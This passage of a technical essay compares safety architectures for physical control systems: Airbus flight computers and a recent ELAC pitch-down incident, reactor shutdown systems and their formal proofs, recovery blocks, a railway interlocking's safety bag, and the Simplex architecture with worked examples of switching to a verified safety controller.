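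On an ELAC, a flipped bit in the command channel should make that channel's order differ from the monitor's, as a reversed gain would, and the computer should then disconnect within a fraction of a second. It is not known why the aircraft still pitched down. The fault message for ELAC 2 and the probable changeover suggest that the comparison, or some other check, detected a problem. The wrong order may have lasted long enough to upset the aircraft before the other computer took over, or it may have come from a part of the software that the comparison did not cover.

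Daniels favours the second explanation. He suspects that L104 added a function that the other channel did not cross-check, and that the software lacked protections such as triple copies. He makes clear that this is conjecture, as Airbus had released no further details when he wrote in May 2026. According to Ladkin, Thales, which makes the ELAC, told Reuters that the function in question depended on software outside Thales's responsibility.

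Ladkin found it especially surprising that the designers "got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". Traverse and colleagues describe how Airbus checks for mistakes in updates. For each new version of a computer's specification, engineers rerun recorded scenarios and compare the results with those of the old version. This test can reveal a new weakness to flipped bits only if some scenarios include flipped bits.

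The NTSB released a preliminary report on 29 January 2026 and was still investigating the cause in August 2026. It describes the design of the ELAC software only as "a possible contributing factor", based on a preliminary assessment by Airbus. EASA (2026) has since replaced its emergency order with directive AD 2026-0134, which clarifies the requirements and offers airlines other ways to comply. The directive attributes the susceptibility to a software update.

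### What dissimilar computers have saved

Two incidents that Traverse and colleagues report from the Airbus fleet are part of the case for using different types of computer. On one A320 flight the air conditioning failed and the rising temperature stopped both ELACs. A batch of these computers contained a component whose temperature range did not quite match the specification. On an A340 flight, a very unusual hardware failure in a single component disabled all three primary computers until a reset restored them. Both aircraft still had their secondary computers, which are of a different type and so did not fail with the others.

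All the main computers were lost on two flights in the fleet's 40 million flight hours, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is fifty times the regulators' limit for a catastrophic failure. If the aircraft had carried only one type of computer, both crews would have had to fly on the mechanical back-up, at least until a reset. Two events are a small sample, and the data come from the manufacturer, but they show that identical computers do fail together in service.

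Both incidents began with hardware and made computers stop working. They are good evidence that a second type of computer keeps control available. They provide much less evidence about whether different software in the two channels of one computer prevents wrong orders, because neither involved one channel catching a programming error in the other. Qantas 72 shows the limit of this protection when the error is in the specification, and the JetBlue event may show another limit if Daniels is right about the missing cross-check.

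Regulations do not clearly require a design to tolerate its own errors. Traverse and colleagues say that manufacturers need this tolerance only if they want a less rigorous development process. Airbus combines a rigorous process with tolerance of design errors, and it has had to work harder to keep its computers different. Fewer companies now make electronic components, so two teams that choose their parts independently are increasingly likely to pick some of the same ones. The teams for the primary and secondary computers therefore agree to use different parts. On the A380, the primary computers use PowerPC processors and the secondary ones use SHARC processors.

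Writing a second control law is also becoming more expensive as the laws become more complex. EASA manages a research project that reconsiders the practice of monitoring flight control laws by comparing two dissimilar ones. One alternative is a monitor with its own requirements, kept as simple as possible, that checks whether the aircraft is approaching a hazardous condition without recalculating the order.

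## Protection systems, acceptance tests and the railway safety bag

A monitor channel that recalculates every elevator command is about as complex as the channel it checks. A checker can be much simpler if it only applies a rule of its own, such as "shut down if the coolant is too hot" or "never move the points under a train", because it doesn't need to work out what the controller should have done. Engineers have used such checkers in reactors, ordinary software and railways.

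### A reactor's separate shutdown systems

At the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario, one computer system controls the reactor and two others can only shut it down. Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, describe a shutdown system as a watchdog that monitors the reactor's measurements and trips the reactor (shuts it down) if they show dangerous behaviour. The control computer is less critical because the shutdown systems should act whatever it does, including when an error in it drives the plant toward a limit.

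Each shutdown system has three channels, each with its own trip computer. In CANDU reactors, the Canadian type used at Darlington, the system trips only when at least two channels find a measurement outside its limits. Suppose each channel wrongly signals a trip 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. False alarms would then trip the system about 3 per cent of the time if one channel were enough, but only about 0.03 per cent of the time with two required. After an unnecessary trip, the operator has to replace the lost power with output from coal or gas plants. Requiring two channels also means that two dead channels can prevent a necessary trip, whereas all three would have to fail if one were enough.

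Voting doesn't protect against programming errors, because the three trip computers in each system are identical. The two shutdown systems therefore differ in hardware, programming languages and development teams, and they stop the reactor in different ways. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. Either can stop the reactor alone. The International Electrotechnical Commission's catalogue of techniques (IEC, 2000) describes the same bias toward safety for two different versions of a simple trip program, where the system can trip if either version signals a trip. Designers can choose this rule only if the machine has a safe state.

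### Proving the trip software

Darlington's shutdown systems were the first in Canada in which software alone made the trip decisions. The original programs had 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and 13,000 lines of Pascal, according to *Parnas Tables*, a talk by Kelly, a retired engineer from the plant's operator. In 1987, three years before the plant came on line, the Canadian regulator raised concerns about the programs and brought in the software engineer David Parnas as a consultant. According to *Qualification of PVS for Systematic Design Verification* (Lawford, 2015), Parnas found the testing surprisingly rigorous but the requirements documents not detailed enough. He recommended writing the requirements as tables, deriving a second set of tables from the finished code, and having an independent team try to prove by hand that the two sets agreed.

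The plant got its licence, but people still cite the difficulty and cost of this work as an argument against tables. Lawford and Wassyng reply that any formal method would have been as hard to apply to software written without proof in mind. When the operator redesigned the systems in the 1990s, it made tables and proofs part of the development process. This simplified example, with invented limits, shows how a table can specify one trip decision:

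| Coolant temperature T | Output |
|---|---|
| T ≥ 600 K | trip |
| 595 K < T < 600 K | same as before |
| T ≤ 595 K | no trip |

The middle row stops the output from flickering when the temperature hovers around 600 K. A program can check that exactly one row of a table applies in every case. If an engineer wrote "T > 600 K" in the first row by mistake, the check would fail because no row would cover a reading of exactly 600 K.

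The engineers then had to prove that the software design does what the tables require. They used a model by Parnas and Madey, which in its simplest form is one equation:

REQ = OUT ∘ SOF ∘ IN

The symbol ∘ means that the function on its right is applied first. IN describes how sensors and converters turn a physical quantity into a number in the computer, SOF what the software does with the number, and OUT how the result acts on the plant. REQ is the behaviour that the tables require. In Lawford and Wassyng's example, the coolant is at 500.3 kelvin, the sensor turns this into 3.4 volts, a converter turns the voltage into the number 2785, and the software turns that into 500 kelvin. This loses 0.3 kelvin, so the equation holds only within a tolerance.

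Although the trip rules are simple, the trip computer in the redesigned first shutdown system has 84 inputs, 27 outputs and 40,000 lines of code, including comments. The engineers divided the designs into more than 200 blocks and proved about 70 per cent of them with PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. For the rest, which involved timing and the order in which the program runs its tasks, they used careful arguments on paper.

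They also repeated by hand everything the tools had proved, because a fault in a tool could have hidden a fault in the design. The tools still helped when something changed, since they could rerun all the proofs overnight and list the failures. Lawford and Wassyng warn against using proof as a reason to test less, because a proof is about a model rather than the real system that is tested.

### What a trip rule can miss

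A protection system needs to know only the plant's measurements and their limits, but the proof assumes that the list of limits is complete. Suppose the only rule limited the temperature in the pipe leaving the core. If the pumps stopped, the hottest water would stay around the fuel, and the sensor in the pipe might still show a normal temperature. The software would meet its requirements and would not trip the reactor. A rule about coolant flow would cover this case, but somebody has to think of it. The Darlington process therefore required a hazard analysis, and the requirements had to address every hazard it found.

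Sizewell B, a British reactor, also has two different protection systems. Betts and Welbourne (1992), in *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*, describe four channels in each, any two of which can trip the reactor. The two systems differ more than Darlington's do, since only the primary one uses computers, according to a ministerial answer in Parliament (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). Even so, Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*, report that common-mode failures, not random ones, limit the reliability that engineers can claim for the two systems.

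Regulators still ask for independent checks of such software. In 2020 the engineering company Atkins won the contract to assess the protection software for two new reactors at Hinkley Point C. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020) reports that the check had to come before any fuel was loaded, and that Atkins expected it to be the largest formal proof yet done with its analysis tool.

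### Recovery blocks

Shutting down is a poor response to an error in a program that people need to keep running. In 1974 Jim Horning, Brian Randell and two colleagues proposed the recovery block, which lets a program discard a bad result and try again with different code. Randell developed the idea in an article the following year. It relies on an acceptance test, which checks a result against a rule without computing the result a second time. (The test that students' programs had to pass in Knight and Leveson's experiment was different, a trial before use.) The cycle has these steps:

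1. The program saves the data that the block may change.
2. It runs its preferred version of the code, called the primary.
3. The acceptance test checks the result. If the result passes, the program keeps it and continues.
4. If the result fails, the program restores the saved data, which removes everything the primary did to them.
5. It runs another version, called the alternate, and tests that result in the same way.
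6. If no version passes, the block reports a failure to the part of the program that called it.

Suppose the task is to sort the list 7, 3, 5. The acceptance test requires the result to be in ascending order and to sum to 15, as the original does. A fast but faulty primary routine overwrites the list with 3, 3, 7. The order is right but the sum is 13, so the result fails the test. The program restores 7, 3, 5 from a saved copy and runs a slower, simpler alternate, which returns 3, 5, 7 and passes. Without the saved copy, the alternate would have started from 3, 3, 7, and the 5 would have been lost.

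The same test accepts 4, 4, 7, which is in order and adds up to 15 but is wrong. A stricter test would check that each number appears exactly as often in the result as in the input, but that takes more code, which may also contain mistakes. If the test is perfect, a recovery block fails only on inputs where every version fails, but an imperfect test can also accept a wrong result from the primary when an alternate would have given the right one.

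Recovery blocks and N-version programming both depend on having several different versions of a program, but a recovery block checks a result with an acceptance test, while N-version programming takes a vote among the versions. Avižienis, who developed N-version programming, notes that voting works the same way whatever the programs do, whereas every service needs its own acceptance test. But a recovery block usually runs only one version. It also doesn't need correct versions to produce matching results, which they may not do when a question has several right answers.

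Acceptance tests work best where checking a result is much easier than producing it, as with the reversal check on the brain-surgery device's coil currents. They are much less suited to elevator orders. A fixed limit accepts an order in the wrong direction, and a test that rejected it would need to know the pilot's request and the aircraft's response, so it would start to resemble a second control law.

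### Why a machine cannot go back

Restoring an earlier state, which engineers call backward recovery, works for the list because the list exists only in memory. It can also work in a control program if the test runs before the computer sends the command. A controller that runs 40 times a second has 25 milliseconds for each pass. If the primary is limited to 8 milliseconds, the alternate to 6, and each test and the restoration to 1, a pass takes at most 17 milliseconds, and the actuator receives only the accepted command. A timer has to stop the primary if it exceeds its limit.

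The method fails when the test detects the error only after the machine has moved. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its program saves the distance to an obstacle, 50 metres. The braking software then fails, and half a second passes before a test notices that the car is not slowing. The program restores the saved state and runs the alternate. The braking needed to stop in a distance d from a speed v is

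a = v² / (2d)

so the alternate asks for 400 / 100 = 4 metres per second squared. But the car has covered 10 metres in the meantime and is now 40 metres from the obstacle, where it needs 400 / 80 = 5. The restored data describe a place the car has left. Reading the sensors again corrects the distance, but if the wet road allows only 4.5 metres per second squared, no program can now stop the car in time.

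The alternative is forward recovery, in which the system moves from its present state to an acceptable one. The IEC considers this especially suitable for real-time systems whose state changes quickly. For the car, it means taking a new reading and braking harder, which works only if the fault is detected while the car can still stop. A backup for a moving machine therefore needs a check on the machine's state as well as on the program's results, and the check must detect a problem early enough for the backup to work.

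Messages cause a similar difficulty. If a program sends a result to other programs and later discards it, those programs may also have to return to earlier states, and so may any programs to which they have sent results. Rushby calls this a domino effect.

### Elektra's safety bag

Railways used interlockings, equipment that prevents conflicting train movements, long before they had computers. Bellini, Nesi and Zaza describe an interlocking as an arrangement of signalling devices that shows a stop signal unless the route is clear and safe. To set a route through a station, the interlocking must move the points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another, and then change the signal to let the train proceed.

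Alcatel Austria, the country's main supplier of railway signalling, began developing an electronic interlocking called Elektra in 1985. Kantz and Koza (1995), in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*, explain that the company gave Elektra two channels with different designs to meet strict safety requirements, and triplicate hardware to keep it available when a component fails. The functional channel handles operators' requests, chooses the order of operations and issues commands to points and signals. The other channel, the safety bag, only checks each command before it takes effect.

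The IEC defines a safety bag as an external monitor on an independent computer, built to a different specification, which ensures that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". Elektra's developers took the safety bag's rules from the railway's safety regulations, which set out when a signal may show "proceed" and when points may move. They wrote the rules in the style of an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. A signalling engineer can compare each rule with the regulation behind it. Because the rules come from the regulations, the safety bag does not automatically inherit a mistake in the functional channel's specification.

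A small example shows what such rules do. Suppose one set of points leads either right, to platform 1, or left, to platform 3, and the rules are:

- Points may move only if no train is on them and no route across them is set.
- A signal may show "proceed" only if the points on the route are locked in the right position, every section of the route is free of trains, and no conflicting route is set.

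An operator requests a route to platform 1, and the functional channel has several faults:

| Situation | Command | Safety bag |
|---|---|---|
| Route empty, points lie left | move points right | accepts |
| Points still moving | signal to "proceed" | vetoes, because the points are not locked |
| Points locked on the right | signal to "proceed" | accepts |
| Train crossing the points | move points left | vetoes, because a train is on them |

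A vetoed command has no effect, so the points stay where they are or the signal continues to show "stop", and the train waits. This suits a railway because a stationary train is normally safe. The functional channel may repeat the command when the conditions are right, as it does in the third row, or staff may have to step in.

If the functional channel had processed the request incorrectly and prepared the route to platform 3, with the points set to the left and the track empty, the safety bag would have accepted every command. The passengers would have arrived safely at the wrong platform. To reject such a route, the safety bag would need the operator's request as an input, and its rules would become more like those of the functional channel.

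Checking commands is not enough when a safe situation becomes unsafe. If a signal already shows "proceed" and a wagon rolls onto the route, the functional channel should change the signal to "stop". If it does nothing, the safety bag has no command to veto. IEC's definition covers this case because it requires the safety bag to monitor the main computer continuously. If the main computer is entering a hazardous state, either the safety bag or the main computer must return the system to a safe state. The safety bag can thus correct some faults of omission if it can turn the signal to "stop" itself.

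### Gaps in the rules

The safety bag must know the position of the points, which sections of track are occupied and which routes are set. If it takes this information from the functional channel, an error in the information affects both channels. Even if it has its own connections to the trackside equipment, it still depends on that equipment. Many railways detect trains by the electrical contact between the wheels and the rails, and rust on the rails can break the contact. Both channels then register an occupied section as empty, and the safety bag accepts a signal that sends a second train into it.

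A missing rule has a similar effect. Railways often require a stretch of track beyond the end of a route to be clear, in case the train brakes late and overruns the signal there. The rules in the example cover only the route itself. Normal traffic does not reveal the gap as long as the functional channel checks the extra stretch. If a programming error removes that check, the functional channel can clear the signal for the route while another train stands just past its end, and the safety bag accepts the command. The accident requires two mistakes, but the missing rule may have been there since the system was installed. Testers can look for such gaps by sending hazardous commands to the safety bag.

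Developers could respond by making the rules stricter than necessary, but this has a drawback even on a railway. When an interlocking refuses a safe movement and the train cannot wait indefinitely, staff may manually authorise the driver to pass the "stop" signal, and the train then moves without the protection of either channel.

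## The Simplex architecture and what it added

Like a recovery block, the Simplex architecture keeps a simple program ready to replace a complex one, but it chooses between them based on the state of the machine they control. It switches to the simple program while that program can still keep the machine safe.

### Changing the software of a running plant

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that turned down an improvement to its production line. Its researchers had raised yield and quality on a pilot plant by changing the order of processing and some settings. The improvement needed only a minor change to the control software, but the technician who had written the software no longer worked there, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped production at a cost of thousands of dollars.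 The line manager persuaded the company not to make the change.

Sha and his colleagues, then at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, developed Simplex so that engineers could replace control software while the plant was running, even if the new software contained errors. The standard protection, several identical computers that vote, did not help. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, its commands differ from those of the other two, so the vote discards them however good the new program is. If they upgrade two, the new program wins every vote, even when a bug makes it wrong. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

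Their solution was to stop requiring identical commands. Two components are analytically redundant if both meet the requirements that matter, even if they behave differently. For example, an airliner's oxygen masks and its pressurised cabin can each keep the passengers alive. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides based on Sha's, uses the example of power steering. A mechanical link meets the requirement that drivers can steer even when the power fails, and the powered system makes steering easier.

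A plant must above all stay out of what Sha and colleagues call mishap states, which involve damage or injury. Hazardous states form a buffer between these and the normal operational states. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap state. A new control program may issue unfamiliar commands as long as the plant stays clear of mishap states.

The upgrade itself happens in stages:

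1. The system starts the new program beside the old one.
2. The new program receives the sensor readings and calculates commands, which the system monitors but does not send to the plant.
3. The system waits for these commands to settle.
4. It switches off the old program's output and switches on the new one's.

A program can behave well during the trial and fail an hour later, so the plant still needs protection afterwards. To demonstrate this protection, the researchers used an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on a small cart that has to keep moving to stop the rod from falling. They invited audience members to rewrite the control program while it was running and insert any bugs they liked. The changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

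A version with three computers also handled hardware faults. One computer, the leader, controls the plant, and the others check whether the plant is behaving acceptably instead of comparing commands. If a majority of the checking computers detect a violation, another computer becomes the leader. The switch happens within twice the longest sampling period in the group, counted from when the violation becomes detectable. If the slowest computer takes a reading every 50 milliseconds, the limit is 100 milliseconds, and the plant must still be recoverable at the end of that time. The plant stayed under control even during deliberate sabotage by someone with full administrator rights on one of the computers.

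### Two controllers and a decision module

Sha (2001), in *Using simplicity to control complexity*, presented the design in a general form, along with a model of how complexity and effort affect software reliability. The advanced controller, a complex, high-performance program, normally drives the machine. The safety controller is a simple program that engineers have verified; it may be slow or clumsy, but it keeps the machine within its safety limits. The decision module chooses in each control period which controller's command goes to the actuators. The safety controller and the decision module make up the trusted component, and *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* confirms that engineers must verify both.

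Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, which Sha supervised, describes several Simplex prototypes. One of them, built for the US Navy, imitates a submarine with a capsule that rises and sinks in a five-foot tank of water. Its simple controller is robust but performs poorly, while the complex one performs better but sometimes issues faulty commands. Researchers also applied Simplex to a controller for the F-16 fighter.

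The advanced controller may contain any error, so the design must keep it from damaging the trusted programs. In the 1995 version, each program can run in its own address space, memory that the hardware protects from other programs. The advanced controller also has no direct connection to the actuators. All its communication goes through the trusted part, which can therefore block it. Safety kernels depend on the same restriction.

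An advanced controller can also do harm by using too much processor time. The operating system can measure that time and stop the controller when it exceeds a budget, but the measuring also takes processor time. Alternatively, the trusted programs can be given a higher priority. If the advanced controller then enters an endless loop, the trusted programs interrupt it at their next scheduled run, find no new command and send the safety controller's command instead. The advanced controller can delay them only while it holds a resource that both need, such as a buffer of sensor readings. Sha and colleagues require an operating system that limits this delay. If the limit is 1 millisecond and the trusted programs need 5 milliseconds of calculation, they finish within 6 milliseconds whatever the advanced controller does.

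### Sorting with a program nobody trusts

Sha explains the principle with a sorting problem in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Engineers have verified a slow program, BubbleSort, but have been unable to verify a faster one, ComplexFastSort. To use the fast program safely, they put the two in separate virtual machines and add a small verified component called "permute", which lets ComplexFastSort rearrange the list but not change, add or delete items.

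When ComplexFastSort finishes, the component checks that each item is at least as large as the one before it. If the list is out of order, or if ComplexFastSort takes longer than promised, BubbleSort sorts the items instead. For a list of 1,000 items the check takes 999 comparisons, while BubbleSort may need 499,500.

Sha's system can't turn 7, 3, 5 into 4, 4, 7, the error that the recovery block's test missed, because rearranging the numbers can't turn a 3 and a 5 into two 4s. The "permute" component is in effect a small safety kernel. It makes some errors impossible, so a simple test can catch all the others. The result is therefore always correct, no matter who or what does the fast sorting. Sha notes that it could even be a person. In the worst case, the system takes the time allowed to ComplexFastSort, plus the time for the check and for BubbleSort.

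A control program has no such test, because often nobody can tell whether a command to an elevator or a motor is correct. Sha argues that this does not matter if engineers can establish that the machine will still be recoverable after executing the command. The decision module rejects any command that might make the machine unrecoverable and allows all others.

### The switching rule

Let x be the state of the machine, for example its position and speed, and let f(x, u) be its state one control period later if the actuators receive the command u. The safety controller's command in state x is s(x). The recoverable region R is a set of states with two properties:

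- Every state in R is within the machine's safety limits.
- If x is in R, then f(x, s(x)) is also in R.

The decision module applies this rule in every period:

send the advanced controller's command u if f(x, u) is in R; otherwise send s(x)

If the machine starts in R, it never leaves. Suppose it is in R at the start of some period. If the decision module sends u, the next state is in R because the module has just checked that it would be. If the module sends s(x), the next state is in R because of the second property. The same argument applies to every later period. This is the induction that proves a kernel's safety predicate, with "x is in R" as the predicate. The proof does not depend on how the advanced controller computes u.

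A decision module that receives only the machine's state has to allow for the worst command the actuators could carry out, so it leaves the advanced controller in charge only if f(x, u) is in R for every possible u. According to Crenshaw, the pendulum prototype uses a similar arrangement. The rod will fall beyond an outer envelope of angles and positions, and the complex controller may drive only within a smaller envelope inside it.

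In control theory, "recoverable region" also has a wider meaning that does not depend on a particular safety controller. *Properties of recoverable region and semi-global stabilization in recoverable region* (Stoorvogel, Saberi and Shi, 2004) studies this region for linear systems with limits on their inputs and states. It contains every state from which some permitted series of commands can bring the system to rest at its target. A Simplex system can use only the part that its own safety controller can handle.

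### An ellipsoid of recoverable states

For most machines the exact region is too complicated to calculate. Engineers often use an ellipsoid, the equivalent of an ellipse in any number of dimensions, that lies inside it:

R = {x : xᵀPx ≤ 1}

P is a square table of numbers, a matrix, that fixes the ellipsoid's size and direction. For example, a crane trolley may travel at most 2 metres to either side of the centre of its rail, at no more than 1 metre per second. If p is its position and v its speed, a matrix with 1/4 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere gives

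xᵀPx = p²/4 + v²

This ellipse reaches 2 metres when the trolley is still and 1 metre per second when it passes the centre, so every state in it is within the limits. For larger problems, engineers write each limit as aᵀx ≤ 1, where a is a list of known numbers. The ellipsoid lies inside that limit if aᵀP⁻¹a ≤ 1.

The safety controller must also keep the trolley in the ellipse. Suppose it continuously adjusts the acceleration to

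u = −p/4 − v/2

The first part pulls the trolley toward the centre like a spring, and the second resists its motion like a damper. The rate at which p²/4 + v² changes is then

pv/2 + 2vu = pv/2 − pv/2 − v² = −v²

This is never positive, so the quantity cannot grow, and a trolley inside the ellipse stays there. Control engineers call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. The motor never needs to supply more than about 0.71 metres per second squared, so the example works for a motor that can deliver 1.

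The decision module has to hand over before the next step could take the trolley out of the ellipse. At 1.4 metres from the centre, moving outward at 0.65 metres per second, the trolley has a value of 0.91 and is still inside. But if a faulty advanced controller accelerated it as hard as possible for one control period of 0.1 seconds, it would be at 1.47 metres and moving at 0.75 metres per second, with a value of 1.10, outside the ellipse. The decision module therefore hands over at once, and the safety controller stops the trolley before it reaches 1.92 metres from the centre.

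The ellipse leaves out some safe states. At 1.6 metres and 0.7 metres per second the value is 1.13, yet the safety controller would stop the trolley at about 1.96 metres. Designers accept this because the check takes only a few multiplications and the proof is only a few lines long.

An ellipsoid also stays manageable as the number of state variables grows. With 12 variables, P contains 78 different numbers, whereas a grid with ten values for each variable would have 10¹² cells. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) criticises most methods for designing safe controllers because they replace the machine's motion with an abstract model whose size grows rapidly with the number of variables. Pordal, Sharifi and Baniasad (2025), in *Ellipsoidal Set-Theoretic Design of Robust Safety Filters for Constrained Linear Systems*, calculate the ellipsoid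 and the matching control law in a single optimisation problem that allows for limits on the commands and for disturbances of a known maximum size.

### A cart and a wall

For a cart that must not hit a wall, R is simple enough to describe without an ellipsoid. The cart moves toward the wall at 8 metres per second, can accelerate or brake at up to 5 metres per second squared, and has a control period of 0.1 seconds. The safety controller has only one command, full braking. A cart moving at speed v needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, so R contains every state in which the wall is at least that far away.

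At 8 metres per second the cart needs 6.4 metres, but a decision module that waited until then would be too late. The advanced controller might accelerate fully for one more period, during which the cart would travel 0.825 metres and reach 8.5 metres per second. It would then need 7.225 metres to stop. With acceleration a, braking b and control period T, the distance at which control must pass is

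vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) = 0.8 + 0.025 + 7.225 = 8.05 metres

Suppose the advanced controller has an error and never brakes. The decision module checks the distance when the wall is 8.4 metres away and leaves the advanced controller in charge, which immediately accelerates as hard as it can. One period later the wall is 7.575 metres away and the cart is moving at 8.5 metres per second. The safety controller takes over and the cart stops 0.35 metres from the wall.

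If the advanced controller had simply held its speed, the next check would have found the cart 7.6 metres from the wall, and the safety controller would have stopped it with 1.2 metres to spare. The decision module can reduce this waste if it examines the actual command instead of assuming the worst:

| Command for the next period | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Distance needed to stop | Minimum distance now |
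|---|---|---|---|---|
| full acceleration | 0.825 m | 8.5 m/s | 7.225 m | 8.05 m |
| hold speed | 0.8 m | 8.0 m/s | 6.4 m | 7.2 m |
| full braking | 0.775 m | 7.5 m/s | 5.625 m | 6.4 m |

At 7.6 metres the module would now let the cart hold its speed, but would still reject full acceleration.

### The older designs with the same cart

A safety kernel that only refuses commands can reject full acceleration when the cart is 8 metres from the wall, but without a braking command the cart still rolls on and hits the wall a second later. The kernel could instead apply the brakes, as the surgical device's kernel sets the coil currents to zero. It would then need the stopping-distance formula and a braking command, so it would amount to a Simplex system with a one-line safety controller. Braking is enough here because a stationary cart is safe. No fixed command keeps an inverted pendulum upright,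 so its safety controller needs a control law.

Suppose instead that a command-monitor pair drives the cart. The command channel's order sticks at full acceleration just when the cart should start braking, and the pair needs three passes to confirm a disagreement. At 10 passes a second, the cart travels 2.625 metres during those three passes and reaches 9.5 metres per second. A spare computer that takes over at once then needs another 9.025 metres to stop the cart, or 11.65 metres in all. At 40 passes a second, the total falls to 7.63 metres. Designers must work out these distances in advance and make the normal braking point early enough, because the comparison doesn't take the wall into account.

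If both channels follow a specification that mistakenly sets the braking point at 5 metres, they agree, so the comparison finds no fault and the cart hits the wall at about 3.7 metres per second. A Simplex system would hand over at 8.05 metres regardless of that specification. But the two channels can detect a stuck order when the wall is still 40 metres away, while the Simplex decision module would do nothing until the cart was close to the wall.

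An acceptance test that only checked whether the commanded acceleration was between −5 and 5 metres per second squared would accept full acceleration toward the wall. A test of the cart's present state, such as "the cart can still stop", is better but detects the danger one period too late. A cart moving at 8 metres per second, 6.5 metres from the wall, passes this test. After another period at constant speed, it is 5.7 metres from the wall and fails the test, but by then it would hit the wall at about 2.6 metres per second even under full braking. Only a test of the predicted next state would work, and the decision module's rule is such a test.

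### What was new and what was lost

Simplex contains older ideas, such as the recovery block's alternate and the simpler backups of flight computers. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a practical example of the principle. By his account, its normal controller is complex and optimised, while its secondary controller uses Boeing 747 control laws that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the states that the secondary one can handle.

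Simplex's main addition was a switching rule that predicts how the machine will behave. Before each step, the decision module checks whether a verified controller could still recover the machine after that step. If not, the module switches to that controller, which keeps the machine running. This matters for machines that have no safe state to stop in. A recovery block does not ensure that its alternate can still recover the machine.

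Simplex also tolerates errors in the advanced controller, as a safety kernel does, but it guarantees a minimum level of control as well. Sha extends the idea to people. After surgery, patients can press a button to give themselves more morphine, and the pump must be safe however often they press it. In some aircraft, a flight guidance system too complex to be certified at the highest level steers an autopilot that is certified at that level.

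This freedom leaves many errors uncorrected. A cart that drives back and forth all day at a safe distance from the wall never triggers a handover, even though it delivers nothing. A command-monitor pair may detect such a fault. Simplex also makes the safety argument depend on physics. The decision module uses the cart's braking power in its calculations every period, whereas Ammann's traffic-light kernel needs no theory of how cars move once engineers have chosen its times.

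Crenshaw considers Simplex useless for problems whose functions don't divide into a minimum needed for safety and extras that users want. For example, a program that must recognise pedestrians in camera images may have no simple version that engineers can verify.

### When the model of the plant is wrong

The proof of the switching rule assumes that the machine behaves as the function f describes, and a real machine may not. Suppose the floor is wet and the cart can brake at only 4 metres per second squared. In the example with the accelerating controller, the safety controller takes over 7.575 metres from the wall, when the cart is moving at 8.5 metres per second. The cart needs about 9 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 3.4 metres per second even though every program has worked as specified.

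Designers can assume the weaker brakes from the start. At 8 metres per second, the system must then switch away from the advanced controller at 9.86 metres instead of 8.05, so that controller loses 1.8 metres of working space even on dry days.

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, explain that physical damage can make the original safety envelope invalid. In their example, damaged wheels increase the friction of the cart that carries the pendulum. They add a verified monitor that estimates how far the machine's motion departs from the model. The system switches to the safety controller when this estimate exceeds a threshold or the state is about to leave the envelope. They also design the safety controller to tolerate a range of changes in the plant. The envelope is again a set of states that this controller never leaves, but they calculate it to allow for the errors that damage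 can cause.

Their guarantee also holds only if the designers know a limit on the size of the disturbance, a minimum time passes between physical failures, and no sensor or actuator fails. It therefore does not cover a worn brake on the cart.

Even for an undamaged pendulum, the usual model is accurate only at small angles, because its equations replace the sine of the rod's angle with the angle itself. At 0.3 radians, about 17 degrees, this is wrong by 1.5 per cent, and the error grows quickly beyond that. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the angle within 0.3 radians, so the region must also exclude states in which the model is inaccurate.

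The decision module also depends on its sensors. If the distance sensor in the cart example reads half a metre too long, the safety controller takes over with 7.075 metres left instead of 7.575. The cart needs 7.225 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 1.2 metres per second. Crenshaw points out that the pendulum prototype could not have coped with a faulty sensor either. When a sensor's inaccuracy is known, she allows for it with a series of margins. For example, if a toy car's position estimate is accurate to 0.25 metres, the simple controller might keep the car 0.5 metres from the walls of its track, and the complex controller would have to keep it 0.75 metres away.

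She tried this approach in an Illinois laboratory where camera-guided model cars sometimes collided. Her Simplex version of the vision system reported the cars correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. It also gave a confidence level for each position, so other programs could stop a car whose position was uncertain.

### Moving the trusted parts to separate hardware

The pendulum's protection against its audience covered bugs in the control program, but the safety controller still ran on the same personal computer as that program. If the operating system crashed, neither controller would run and the rod would fall. If it mixed up the two programs' memory, the proof of the switching rule would no longer apply to what the computer did.

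In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) argued that earlier designs, even with formally verified protection at the application level, left the machine vulnerable to errors in the operating system, the middleware (the software that connects programs) and the microprocessor. Their System-Level Simplex design puts the trusted parts in separate hardware. A tool checks a description of the system's architecture and uses it to generate the circuit description for this hardware in VHDL, a language for designing digital circuits.

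The advanced controller stays on an ordinary processor and operating system. If either crashes, the circuit receives no usable command from the advanced controller and uses the safety controller's command instead. No other program competes for the circuit's time. Sha had already proposed building such a circuit on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure after manufacture, because it would run no operating system and so be immune to operating-system faults.

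Bak and colleagues built a pendulum this way and deliberately introduced faults into its control software and operating system, which the design withstood. They also applied the design to a heart pacemaker and compared its guarantees with those of an earlier generation of the device. In a later industrial case study, *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety*, Bak (2009) used model checking, in which a program searches every state a design can reach, both to help develop the decision module and to verify it. He then generated the circuit from the result.

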